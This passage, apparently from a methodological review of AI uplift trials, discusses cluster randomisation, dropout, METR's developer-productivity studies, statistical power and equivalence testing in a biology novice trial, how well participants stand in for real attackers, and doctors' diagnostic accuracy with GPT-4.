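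*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people interact. If students talk mostly to classmates, for example, researchers can assign whole classes to AI or no AI. This method, called cluster randomisation, requires many more participants because classmates tend to get similar results. The usual formula multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between classes. With 25 students per class and ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4, so a trial that needs 250 students when assigning them individually needs 850 when assigning whole classes.

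Cluster randomisation also changes what the trial measures, because the result includes the benefit of having classmates who use AI. This suits a school deciding whether to give everyone access, but not a researcher studying someone working alone.

### Participants who leave

When people drop out, researchers lose outcomes they need for a full intention-to-treat comparison. Suppose each arm has 100 people. Everyone in the AI arm stays, and 40 succeed. In the control arm, 20 people leave, and 20 of the remaining 80 succeed. Among those who stayed, the success rates are 40% and 25%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. But if all 20 who left would have failed, the control rate among all 100 is 20% and the uplift is 20 points. If all 20 would have succeeded, the control rate is 40% and there is no uplift.

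Reporting this range is more honest than picking a number inside it, but the range can be too wide to be useful. The best remedy is to find the people who left and persuade them to take the final test. In a study of attackers, it may also be reasonable to count people who gave up as failures, since an attacker who gives up has failed.

Completion time is harder to analyze than success, because a person who abandons a task has no completion time. If participants working without AI abandon their hardest tasks, only the quicker tasks are left to compare, and working without AI looks faster than it is.

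Groups can become less comparable even when the same number of people drop out of each. Suppose twenty people leave each arm of a study. Those leaving the AI arm might be capable people who got bored, while those leaving the control arm were struggling. The people remaining in the control arm would then be more capable, on average, than those remaining in the AI arm.

### Participants who know they have AI

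Participants nearly always know whether they have AI, and this can change how they work. Someone who expects AI to help may persist longer, or may keep prompting it when it would be quicker to do the task without it. A control participant who had hoped for a chatbot may lose interest, which makes uplift look larger, or may try to prove they don't need one, which makes it look smaller.

These expectancy effects are a particular problem for the correction described above, because assignment can then affect results without changing who uses AI. A control participant who obeys the rules but performs worse out of discouragement would still make the corrected estimate too high.

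Researchers could give the controls a weak chatbot and not tell anyone which version they have. That would make the groups' expectations more similar, but the study would then measure the advantage of a strong model over a weak one. Researchers could also test the effect of expectations by giving everyone in the AI arm the same model and randomly telling half of them that it performs very well at the task and the other half that nobody has tested it. Any difference in results between the halves would come from what they were told. This would be easy to do in a one-hour online study, and it would show whether longer trials need to account for expectations.

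### How well the remedies work

Blocking AI on participants' devices works best when researchers supply the devices and watch the room. Practitioners suggested using restricted Chromebooks and blocking sites across the network. Active Site's laboratory trial similarly used firewalls and supplied phones. But blocking does little to control what participants read at home, so it suits a study lasting an afternoon better than one lasting several weeks.

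Putting the groups in separate rooms or scheduling them at separate hours makes it harder for them to share advice, but it can also introduce a new difference between them. If the AI group works in one room with a helpful supervisor and the control group works in another, researchers can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the supervisor. They can reduce this problem by using several rooms for each group and rotating the staff.

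Usage logs provide the rates of AI use needed for the correction, but they cover only the devices and accounts that researchers can see. Researchers can fill some of the gap by promising, after the study, not to penalise anyone who admits to breaking the rules. A participant who used AI on his own phone then has less reason to hide it.

Mistakes in either kind of record bias the corrected estimate in a predictable direction. If 15% of controls used AI but only 5% admit it, the researcher in the earlier example will divide 15 points by 0.85 and get 17.6, which is too low. If the logs count everyone who glanced at an AI-written search summary as a user, they might show 30% of controls using AI. The researcher will then divide by 0.60 and get 25, which is too high. A sensible report would give the uncorrected difference first, then the corrected one under a strict and a loose definition of use.

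Several practitioners also stressed giving people a reason to comply rather than relying on catching those who don't. A bonus for following the rules would do this. Blind scoring, which Active Site used, prevents assessors' expectations from affecting the marks, but it doesn't change what participants expect.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

METR's trial of programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), is unusually good for examining these threats because the researchers published so many of their checks. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years.

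Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it wasn't, they could use search engines but no generative AI. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average.

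Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers mattered much less than in a trial that gives AI to eight people and withholds it from eight others. Developers also had to define their tasks before learning whether they could use AI, so the assignment could not influence how they divided the work. In some workplace studies that count pieces of code submitted, AI can seem to raise output just because people split the same work into smaller pieces.

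The main estimate came from the equation

log *T* = α + β·AI + δ·log *F* + ε

where *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else that affected the time. The percentage change in time is *e*^β − 1. It came out at +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so developers took longer when they could use AI.

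The raw averages gave a larger slowdown of 34%. But among the finished tasks, those that allowed AI looked slightly harder from the start. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. The equation adjusts for this difference, which is why its estimate is smaller.

### Did the comparison hold up?

Becker and colleagues recorded developers' screens and labelled a sample of the recordings. Developers used AI in 3 of the 54 recordings where it wasn't allowed, and didn't use it in about 16% of those where it was. The gap in use was therefore about 78 percentage points. Dividing the 19% slowdown by 0.78 would put the slowdown from using AI at about 24%. But the 16% figure excludes AI autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types. Developers used autocomplete on the vast majority of tasks that allowed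 AI, so the real gap in use was probably larger and 24% is probably too high. It is safer to report the 19% slowdown as the effect of allowing AI.

Dropout is a bigger concern. Developers did not get to 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it, which is about even. But they deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task proved too hard. If they gave up on hard tasks more readily when they couldn't use AI, the no-AI condition would end up with fewer finished tasks, and those tasks would be easier. The data fit this pattern, with 110 finished tasks without AI and 136 with it, and forecasts of 106 minutes without AI and 116 with it.

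Chance could easily produce both differences. A split at least as uneven as 136 to 110 happens about one time in ten with a fair coin. Becker and colleagues asked developers about the dropped tasks and reviewed them by hand, and found no sign that the assignment caused developers to drop them. The adjustment for forecasts removes any differences in difficulty that developers could foresee, but not differences they discovered only after starting. Some of the 19% could therefore be due to unequal dropout, though there is no direct evidence of this.

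Spillover can occur between tasks when the same person works both with and without AI. A developer might learn something about the code from AI and use it later on a task without AI. That would make the tasks without AI quicker, so the trial would exaggerate the slowdown. Becker and colleagues also note that developers could choose the order of their tasks after seeing the assignments. If they saved the AI tasks for when they were tired, AI would look slower. Nobody reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't see developers' whole working day, so they couldn't rule it out.

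Developers' expectations could also have biased the results, because they knew when they had AI and the main outcome was the time they reported spending. But they believed AI made them faster, so any bias in their reports should have made a slowdown look smaller. For the same tasks, screen recordings showed a 25% slowdown and self-reports showed 24%. Several developers said that being in a study had sometimes led them to overuse AI, which may have added to the slowdown.

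### Why developers thought they were faster

Before the tasks, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, their later estimate implies 80 minutes with AI, while the trial's estimate implies 119. Experts who read a detailed description of the study were no more accurate. Economists predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

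Developers were fairly good at judging their work in general. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the time tasks actually took. They were also right about where AI would help more, since it didn't slow them down on the one-third of tasks where they had predicted the biggest savings. But they misjudged AI's overall effect, which is hard to learn from experience because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without.

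Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more prompting, waiting for answers and checking them. The lower effort may also help explain why 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

The developers' over-optimism about AI probably contributed to the slowdown, because they were free to ignore AI and could have stopped using it if they had noticed it slowing them down. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five likely factors, along with developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the size of the code. High expectations therefore don't always inflate measured uplift. Here they seem to have led people to keep using a tool that slowed them down.

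### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a more varied group of developers, and described the results in a February update (METR, 2026). Ten of the original 16 took part, along with 47 new ones, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
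| 10 of the original developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the returning developers changed from a slowdown with AI to a speedup, so *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, is wrong to call it "essentially unchanged". Both new intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The change between the trials is stronger evidence. If AI's effect had stayed the same, a change this large in either direction would happen only about 2% of the time, according to a rough calculation that treats the two estimates for the original developers as independent. But six of the original developers are missing from the later estimate, and the tasks were different.

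METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any speedup, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason, though METR doesn't say what share of tasks they withheld. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

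METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but that the lower pay contributed. The refusals are therefore not a reliable measure of how much more developers had come to value AI.

### Before or after the coin toss

Withholding tasks can make the measured benefit of AI smaller than the real one. Suppose developers have 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time on 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so doing all 100 with AI takes 75 hours, a saving of 25%. Now suppose the developers withhold from the trial 30 of the 50 tasks on which AI helps. The remaining 70 tasks take 70 hours without AI and 60 with it, so the trial measures a saving of about 14%.

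The comparison is still fair when selection happens before randomisation, but the result describes only the tasks or people selected. Because researchers assign the 70 tasks at random, 14% is the correct answer for those tasks, but not for the developers' whole workload. If keen AI users refuse to join, the result describes the people who were willing to work without AI.

Selection after randomisation is a more serious problem. Suppose AI has no effect on how long tasks take, and each condition starts with 25 one-hour tasks and 25 three-hour tasks, so the average is two hours in both. Developers then abandon 15 of the long tasks in the condition without AI. The 35 tasks left there average about 1.57 hours, so tasks seem to take 27% longer with AI. Unlike the 14%, this number isn't the true effect for any set of tasks or people, because it comes from comparing a full set of tasks with one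 that has lost most of its long ones. Adjusting for forecasts could correct the bias in this example, but only because the length of each task was obvious in advance.

METR's second trial had both problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This could bias the result in either direction. If developers abandoned the tasks that proved unexpectedly hard without AI, the trial would understate AI's benefit. But if the developer who finished only tasks with AI was faster than the others, the trial could overstate the benefit, because his times would count only toward the AI results.

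METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. That is reasonable for the withheld tasks, especially since the 2025 trial showed that developers could tell where AI would help more. It is less certain for the results as a whole, because two other problems could each push the estimates up or down. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Others said the quality of the finished work differed between the conditions.

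### Changing the design

METR said in February that it was changing the study's design, and listed six lines of research without settling on one. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, could persuade keen AI users to take part, since giving up AI for two days is easier than giving it up for half of several months' work. Assigning developers fixed tasks would prevent them from withholding tasks, but would lose one of the main strengths of the 2025 trial, that people did real work on code they knew well.

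METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. That would remove the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but as METR points out, even more people might refuse to join. The study would also need a larger sample, because differences in skill between developers would affect the comparison again.

The other three lines don't depend on people agreeing to work without AI. METR plans to keep testing what AI agents can do alone, to study records of how developers use AI, and to improve its questionnaires. According to TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*, METR published a survey in May 2026 in which technical staff believed AI had made them about twice as valuable to their organisations. Value is not the same as speed, and the 2025 trial is a good reason not to treat such beliefs as measurements of either. (The article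 also implies that the second trial never took place, which is wrong.)

If developers object to doing half their tasks without AI, it might also help to withhold it from only one task in ten. Assignment would still be random and the comparison fair, but the trial would need about 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision. Researchers could also ask developers to list and forecast every task they plan to do, including those they refuse to submit. They would then know how much work was missing and how much time developers expected AI to save on it.

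## When does a null result show that there is no effect?

One forum post about OpenAI's 2024 biology trial was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, but OpenAI had said only that the gain in scores was not large enough to be conclusive. A small trial can easily find no significant effect without ruling out a large one. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs evidence that rules out a large effect.

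### What Active Site's trial could have detected

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. It depends on the size of the effect, the number of participants, the significance threshold and, when the outcome is pass or fail, the pass rate.

Active Site planned its laboratory trial around a large effect, assuming that 18.8% of novices would complete the three core tasks without AI and 40.4% would with it. It calculated the 18.8% by assuming that 53% would pass cell culture, 42% virus production and 58.5% cloning, and that people who passed cell culture would be more likely to pass virus production. About 32% would then pass both, and 58.5% of 32% is roughly 18.8%. With completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, about 75 people per arm would give a 90% chance of a significant result.

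In the end, 5.2% of the AI arm and 6.6% of the control arm completed the tasks. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected 27% with AI and 12% without. Even if those forecasts had been right, the trial would have needed about 115 people per arm for the same power.

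Five of the 76 controls succeeded, so the result would have been significant only if at least 13 of the 77 people with AI had succeeded, a success rate more than two and a half times that of the controls.

The team later recalculated the trial's power using odds ratios (the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it). At a control success rate of 6.6%, the odds are about 0.070. An odds ratio of 2 doubles them to 0.141, which is a success rate of 12.3%. Doubling the odds therefore nearly doubles the success rate when success is rare, but raises it proportionally much less when success is common. In cell culture, it would raise the control arm's rate from 55.3% to 71.2%.

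The team estimated the trial's power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3, so the trial would probably have missed an effect that nearly doubled completion. The 36% figure seems too high, because it appears to assume the test named in the original registration. The team switched to Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable with small counts but also more conservative, and which lowers the power for an odds ratio of 2 to about 24%.

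### What the interval rules out

Once a trial is over, its confidence interval is more useful than its power, because the interval gives the range of effects that fit the data. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. Active Site's risk ratio of 0.79 had an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a rate anywhere from about a quarter of the control rate to about 2.6 times the control rate.

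The p-value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. Readers can easily mistake this for a 76% chance that AI makes no difference.

The trial looks more informative when the effect is measured as a difference between success rates. The AI arm's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The team had planned for a rise of 21.6 points, which is a risk ratio of 2.15. The data clearly exclude a 21.6-point rise, so the trial is good evidence that AI didn't enable an extra fifth of novices to finish. But they don't exclude a ratio of 2.15, so AI could still have doubled a small success rate. For example, a rise from 4% to 9% fits the intervals for both the difference and the ratio, and would matter a great deal if each success could kill many people.

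An approximate formula for the uncertainty in the risk ratio shows why the interval is so wide:

SE(log risk ratio) = √(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₀)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of successes in the AI and control arms, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of people in those arms. With 4 and 5 successes, 1/*a* and 1/*b* add up to 0.45, while the terms for arm size add up to less than 0.03, so precision depends almost entirely on the nine successes. In cell culture, 95 of the same 153 people succeeded, and the interval's upper limit is only 1.7 times its lower limit, compared with 11 times for the core sequence. By the rules Active Site used in its planning, detecting a doubling takes about 95 people per arm from a baseline of 18.8% and about 350 from a baseline of 6.6%.

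### Pooling the tasks afterwards

After the trial, the team fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks, using 279 passes instead of nine completions. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it. This model assumed that AI's effects on the tasks vary around a common average, so results from the other tasks inform the estimate for a task with few successes. It also allowed for some participants being better at every task. For a "typical" task of this kind, including one that nobody had tested, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

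Borrowing information across tasks is questionable if AI helped with cell culture but gave bad advice on cloning. Five tasks are also too few to show how much AI's effect varies between tasks, so the estimate for a sixth task depends partly on the prior.

The estimate is weaker evidence than the planned analysis because the team decided to pool the tasks only after seeing how few people had succeeded. Other researchers with the same data might have pooled different tasks or used another model. The team compared four models and chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting, but its score of −309.0 was barely better than the −310.8 for the equivalent model without pooling. However, all four models gave similar average effects. The pooled result is a sensible starting point for planning another trial, but it doesn't establish the "modest performance benefit" that the paper's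 abstract describes, since its interval is also consistent with no effect or some harm.

The original and pooled intervals both end at 2.62 by coincidence, so the match does not mean that one confirms the other.

| | Planned analysis | Pooled analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Outcome | Completing all three core tasks | Passing a typical task, including an untested one |
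| Information used | Nine completions | 279 passes, a prior and the pooling assumption |
| Meaning of 95% | The method captures the true ratio in 95% of repeated trials | If the model is right, the ratio has a 95% probability of being in this range |

### Which result counts?

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data, so that readers can tell which analyses the researchers chose in advance. Active Site registered its main outcome before participants started and its detailed analysis plan during the trial, before the analysts knew which participants had AI.

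In cell culture, 68.8% of everyone assigned to use AI passed, compared with 55.3% of everyone assigned to work without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Without a plan, the team could have reported the second comparison as its main result. The plan made the first one primary, which was right because AI could have affected who kept attending.

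Testing several outcomes creates another opportunity to pick a favourable result. The Active Site trial had four secondary outcomes, one for each task after pipetting. If AI affected none of them and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by four, and neither cell culture result would meet the new threshold of 0.0125. The team made no correction, arguing that each task measures a distinct skill. That is reasonable for a reader who wanted to know about cell culture before the trial began, but not for one who chose it because it had the lowest p-value. Correction also reduces power, a serious drawback when the concern is missing a real effect.

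Researchers can also change what counts as success. On the second day, Active Site relaxed the pipetting standard that participants had to meet before moving on to later tasks, because few were meeting it. It also lowered the amount of DNA required in the cloning task before anyone submitted a sample, because the kits couldn't produce the original amount. Both changes, like the later cut to the pass mark for virus production, came before anyone analysing the data knew which group was which.

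Even a blind change to a measure can alter what a result means. In the AI arm, 14 people passed virus production but only 10 reached its supposedly easier milestone, probably because the team lowered the pass mark but not the milestone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers not to change their measures during a study or, if they must, to report the results under both versions. Reporting both is the more useful rule, because keeping a pass mark that nobody can reach would waste the trial.

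### A stricter threshold for new claims

Kelly and colleagues also recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, following a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues. They argue for this strictness because early studies set precedents in a new field and researchers have many ways to analyse their data. They allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. The stricter threshold would reduce false positives. Among 1,000 well-run trials of tools that have no effect, about 50 would have a p-value below 0.05 and about 5 would have one below 0.005.

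A significance threshold of 0.005 would also cause researchers to miss more real effects. In the invented trial from the start, AI raised success from 20% to 30%, and nearly 300 people per arm gave an 80% chance of detecting this increase at a threshold of 0.05. With the same number of people, the chance falls to about 50% at 0.005, and restoring it to 80% takes nearly 500 people per arm.

In safety testing, a missed effect might put a dangerous model on sale, which can be much worse than a false alarm that delays a useful model or burdens it with unnecessary safeguards. Kelly and colleagues propose their threshold for claims, not for release decisions. They want researchers to treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, and warn that a non-significant result doesn't imply that there is no effect. A developer could follow their advice and still add safeguards after a result of p =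 0.03.

It is dangerous to treat a model as safe until a trial finds significant uplift, because a stricter significance threshold or a smaller trial then makes the model easier to release.

### Testing whether uplift is small enough

Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof. Before the trial, researchers state the largest uplift they would tolerate, called the margin. They then presume that the true uplift is at least that large unless the top of the confidence interval is below the margin. (A full equivalence test also checks the bottom of the interval, to exclude a large harmful effect on performance, but that matters less in a study of misuse.) A small trial has a wide interval, so it will usually fail the test.

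Active Site designed its trial to detect uplift, not to rule it out, so its data can only illustrate the method. The data would pass with a margin of 10 percentage points, because the upper end of the interval is 6.9, but would fail with a margin of 5 points or a risk ratio of 2. A margin chosen now would not give a valid test, because whoever chose it would already know the result.

Small margins require large trials. Suppose AI has no effect and 6.6% of people succeed in both arms. For an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level, researchers would need roughly these numbers:

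| Largest tolerable uplift | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 75 |
| 5 percentage points | 300 |
| 2 percentage points | 1,900 |

Paskov and colleagues found a median sample size of 110 participants. A trial of that size with a 20% success rate in both arms can reliably rule out only uplifts of about 19 percentage points or more, enough to nearly double the success rate.

An equivalence test can also give false reassurance. If Active Site had set a task so hard that nobody in either arm succeeded, the confidence interval for the difference would have ended at about 4.8 points, and the trial would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. Researchers could guard against this by adding a third group with help that ought to work, such as a human tutor. If that group did no better than the controls, the task was too hard to reveal uplift.

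Contamination also makes passing easier, because it shrinks the measured difference. It seems to have been a minor problem for Active Site. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 controls admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which benchmark scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and to say when they set those thresholds. They don't extend this rule to uplift studies, but they say that reports on such studies should make clear what the experiment had enough power to show. A margin set in advance would give an uplift study such a threshold and make clear what it had enough power to show.

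Choosing the margin is harder than running the test, because the right margin depends on how many people might attempt an attack and how much harm each success would do. If 1,000 people tried, an uplift of 2 percentage points would mean 20 more successes. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the tolerable uplift may be far smaller than any affordable trial could exclude. In that case, a null result can't show that the model is safe, and the developer needs other evidence or safeguards that don't depend on the uplift being small.

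## Do the participants resemble the people of concern?

Even a trial large enough to rule out a dangerous uplift would rule it out only for people like its participants. Studies of misuse inform decisions about people who want to cause harm, but researchers can't recruit such people, because they have good reason to stay hidden and no ethics board would approve a study that trained them. Paskov and colleagues found that researchers rely on stand-ins, such as students and professionals, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from an attacker's. Cost also limits whom researchers can recruit. One practitioner who wanted to study lawyers recruited law students because practising lawyers charge too much for their time.

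Active Site's laboratory trial used a typical group of stand-ins. The team recruited novices around Boston, partly through local universities. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many were science students. Everyone had to be free for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks, which rules out most people with full-time jobs.

General ability mattered too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that participants in the control arm who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning had higher odds of succeeding at cell culture (odds ratio 1.95). The odds ratio in the AI arm was almost the same (1.84), though not statistically significant, and a direct test found no sign that AI's effect depended on reasoning scores. These results don't show that AI makes up for lower ability, and a less able group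 would probably have succeeded less often in both arms.

### What the stand-ins lack

Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but an hourly wage pays the same whether an experiment succeeds or fails. Larger rewards for success might bring participants' determination closer to an attacker's. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that pay can attract people who care mainly about the money, and that it must not be large enough to coerce anyone.

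Determination matters because it changes how many times someone tries. Suppose a procedure works 1% of the time without AI and 2% with it. If attempts are independent, a person's chance of eventually succeeding is *p* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*), where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt and *q* is the chance of giving up after each failure.

| Chance of giving up after a failure | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
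|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 1.9 points | 1.98 |
| 1% | 50% | 67% | 17 points | 1.34 |

AI helps equally on each attempt in both rows, but a trial of people who give up easily would greatly understate the extra successes among determined attackers and overstate the risk ratio.

The Los Alamos pilot gave its participants a second attempt. According to its results table, two more controls and one more person with AI then finished the task, although the paper's text is inconsistent about the controls. This narrowed the AI group's lead from two people to one, but five people per arm are too few to establish a pattern.

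Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest using persistence to choose the sample size. For an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, they would put about 100 people in the AI arm, to observe a kind of success that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success. Also, 100 people who each try once are not equivalent to one person who tries 100 times, because the one person can learn from mistakes.

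Attackers may also work in teams, while Active Site's participants worked alone. To complete the core tasks, a team would need at least one member who could pass cloning and at least one who could pass virus production, which required success at cell culture. Based on the trial's results, four people working separately would cover both tasks roughly 29% of the time at the control arm's success rates and 30% at the AI arm's. Individuals completed the core tasks 6.6% of the time in the control arm and 5.2% in the AI arm. Teamwork would therefore have raised success about fivefold while leaving the measured effect of AI close to zero. These estimates depend on few successes and ignore anything teammates might teach each other.

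An attacker with money can buy better equipment or pay someone for advice, and one without money can ask strangers for help under a pretext. A stranger's help could reduce uplift by duplicating the AI's advice, or increase it by demonstrating a technique that the AI can't teach, since the attacker may then get far enough to benefit from the AI's other advice. Researchers could let both arms post on forums and send emails, although chatbots would probably write some of the replies to the control arm.

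Researchers could also test directly whether motivation matters by randomly offering half of each arm a large bonus for success. If uplift were similar with and without the bonus, the gap between a paid student and a determined attacker would be less worrying. But detecting a 10-point difference in uplift between the two halves takes about four times as many people as detecting a 10-point uplift in the whole trial.

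### Novices or experts?

Critics argue that novice trials study the wrong people for assessing biological risk. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before beginners do. If developers wait for a trial in which novices succeed, trained people may already have been using similar models for months or years.

The critics also point to past attackers. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in biology and chemistry. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Aum's attempted biological attacks failed despite its members' training, which suggests that trained people face obstacles that AI might remove.

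One reply is that novices far outnumber trained people. The number of extra successful attacks from a group is roughly its size, multiplied by the share who would attempt an attack and by the uplift in each attacker's chance of success. If a country has 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists, and one person in a million would attempt an attack, it would have 100 untrained attackers and 0.1 trained ones. An uplift of 0.1 percentage points among the untrained would produce 0.1 extra successes, while an uplift of 50 points among the trained would produce 0.05.

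This arithmetic is sensitive to its assumptions. If trained attackers killed ten times as many people per successful attack, they would account for most of the extra harm. The result would also change if biologists were more likely than other people to attempt a biological attack, perhaps because they know it is possible. And if novices have no chance of success even with AI, they would add no extra harm, however many of them there are.

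It is also doubtful that experts always show uplift first. OpenAI's 2024 trial fits the critics' prediction, since GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy more than the students'. But in RAND's trial on practice networks, AI raised completion of the easiest attack more among novices than among technical participants. Neither result is conclusive, but the order might vary because an expert who can already do a task has little to gain from AI, however well she uses it. Experts may well still be the first to reach a dangerous level of performance with AI, even if their uplift is smaller.

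People with some relevant training, such as a biology degree but little work with viruses, may be the best group to test for an early warning. They far outnumber experts and may lack only a few pieces of knowledge that a model could supply. Novice trials would still be useful. According to METR's post on the Active Site trial, that trial helped establish how well novices do, which had been a major point of disagreement.

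### Why expert teams are hard to test

A trial of expert teams yields one result per team, so twenty teams of five would take 100 experts but give only 20 results to compare. The experts would also have to leave their own work, perhaps for months.

Measuring success is harder too. Active Site's novices followed established procedures, so the team could check their work against a known DNA sequence or a cell count. A new design has no known result to check against, and judges may disagree about whether it would work. METR also says that research with both peaceful and harmful uses requires more responsible oversight. A task has to challenge skilled people but produce nothing dangerous if they succeed, which is difficult to arrange when the aim is to find out what new things they could do. METR still considers such trials feasible and wants researchers to start piloting study designs now.

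Random assignment keeps the comparison fair even when the experts range from recent PhDs to professors with twenty years of experience, a range that some critics worry is too wide to give a stable baseline. Researchers can make the comparison more precise with a crossover design, in which each expert does one problem with AI and another without it. Half of the experts would use AI first, and the researchers would randomise which problem came with AI. If experts' scores on the two problems correlate at 0.7, a crossover with 15 experts is about as precise as a trial that divides 100 experts between two arms.

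Those 15 experts would need two problems of similar difficulty, and working on the first must not teach them anything that helps with the second. Researchers could do this with short troubleshooting problems, but it would be much harder with a project that takes a team six months.

### Skill with AI

Knowing biology and knowing how to use a chatbot are separate skills. A virologist may write poor prompts, while someone with no laboratory experience may be very good at getting a model to find its own mistakes. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and in an uplift study the participants do most of it. METR points out that such a study measures a model's capability and its users' ability together.

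Active Site's four-hour course covered prompting, reading documents, spotting false answers and using images. The exercises were general and did not use examples from the study. People in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The 40% who never uploaded an image had been introduced to the feature in the course, so not knowing about it probably isn't the whole explanation. Some may not have seen how it applied to a dish of cells, and others may have tried it in the course and found it unhelpful.

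Heavier users of AI were not significantly more successful at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). Nor were people who uploaded more images (0.95, 0.59 to 1.52).

These comparisons aren't randomised, because participants decided how much to use AI. An invented AI arm of 100 people shows how large a benefit their choices could hide. Half are quick learners, who would succeed 75% of the time with light use of AI, and half are strugglers, who would succeed 45% of the time. Heavy use adds 20 points for everyone. If 10 quick learners and 40 strugglers use AI heavily, the results are:

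- Heavy users: (10 × 95%) + (40 × 65%) = 35.5 successes among 50 people, or 71%
- Light users: (40 × 75%) + (10 × 45%) = 34.5 successes among 50 people, or 69%

Heavy use seems to add 2 points when it really adds 20. If the quick learners were the heavy users instead, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. The amount of use is also a poor measure of skill, because a practised user may get a good answer with one prompt while a beginner may get a bad answer after ten. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning half the AI arm to a longer course built around laboratory problems.

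### Models alone and people using them

Medical trials give some of the clearest comparisons between a model working alone and people using it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which group each doctor was in.

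The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial took place in late 2023, so it doesn't show how much current models would help doctors, but it shows how far people using a model can fall short of what the model achieves alone. Failure to use GPT-4 can't explain the gap, because all 22 doctors in the GPT-4 group whose transcripts survived had used it.

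Goh and colleagues suspect that prompting was part of the problem. They had refined the prompt used to test GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own prompts. The doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test these explanations.

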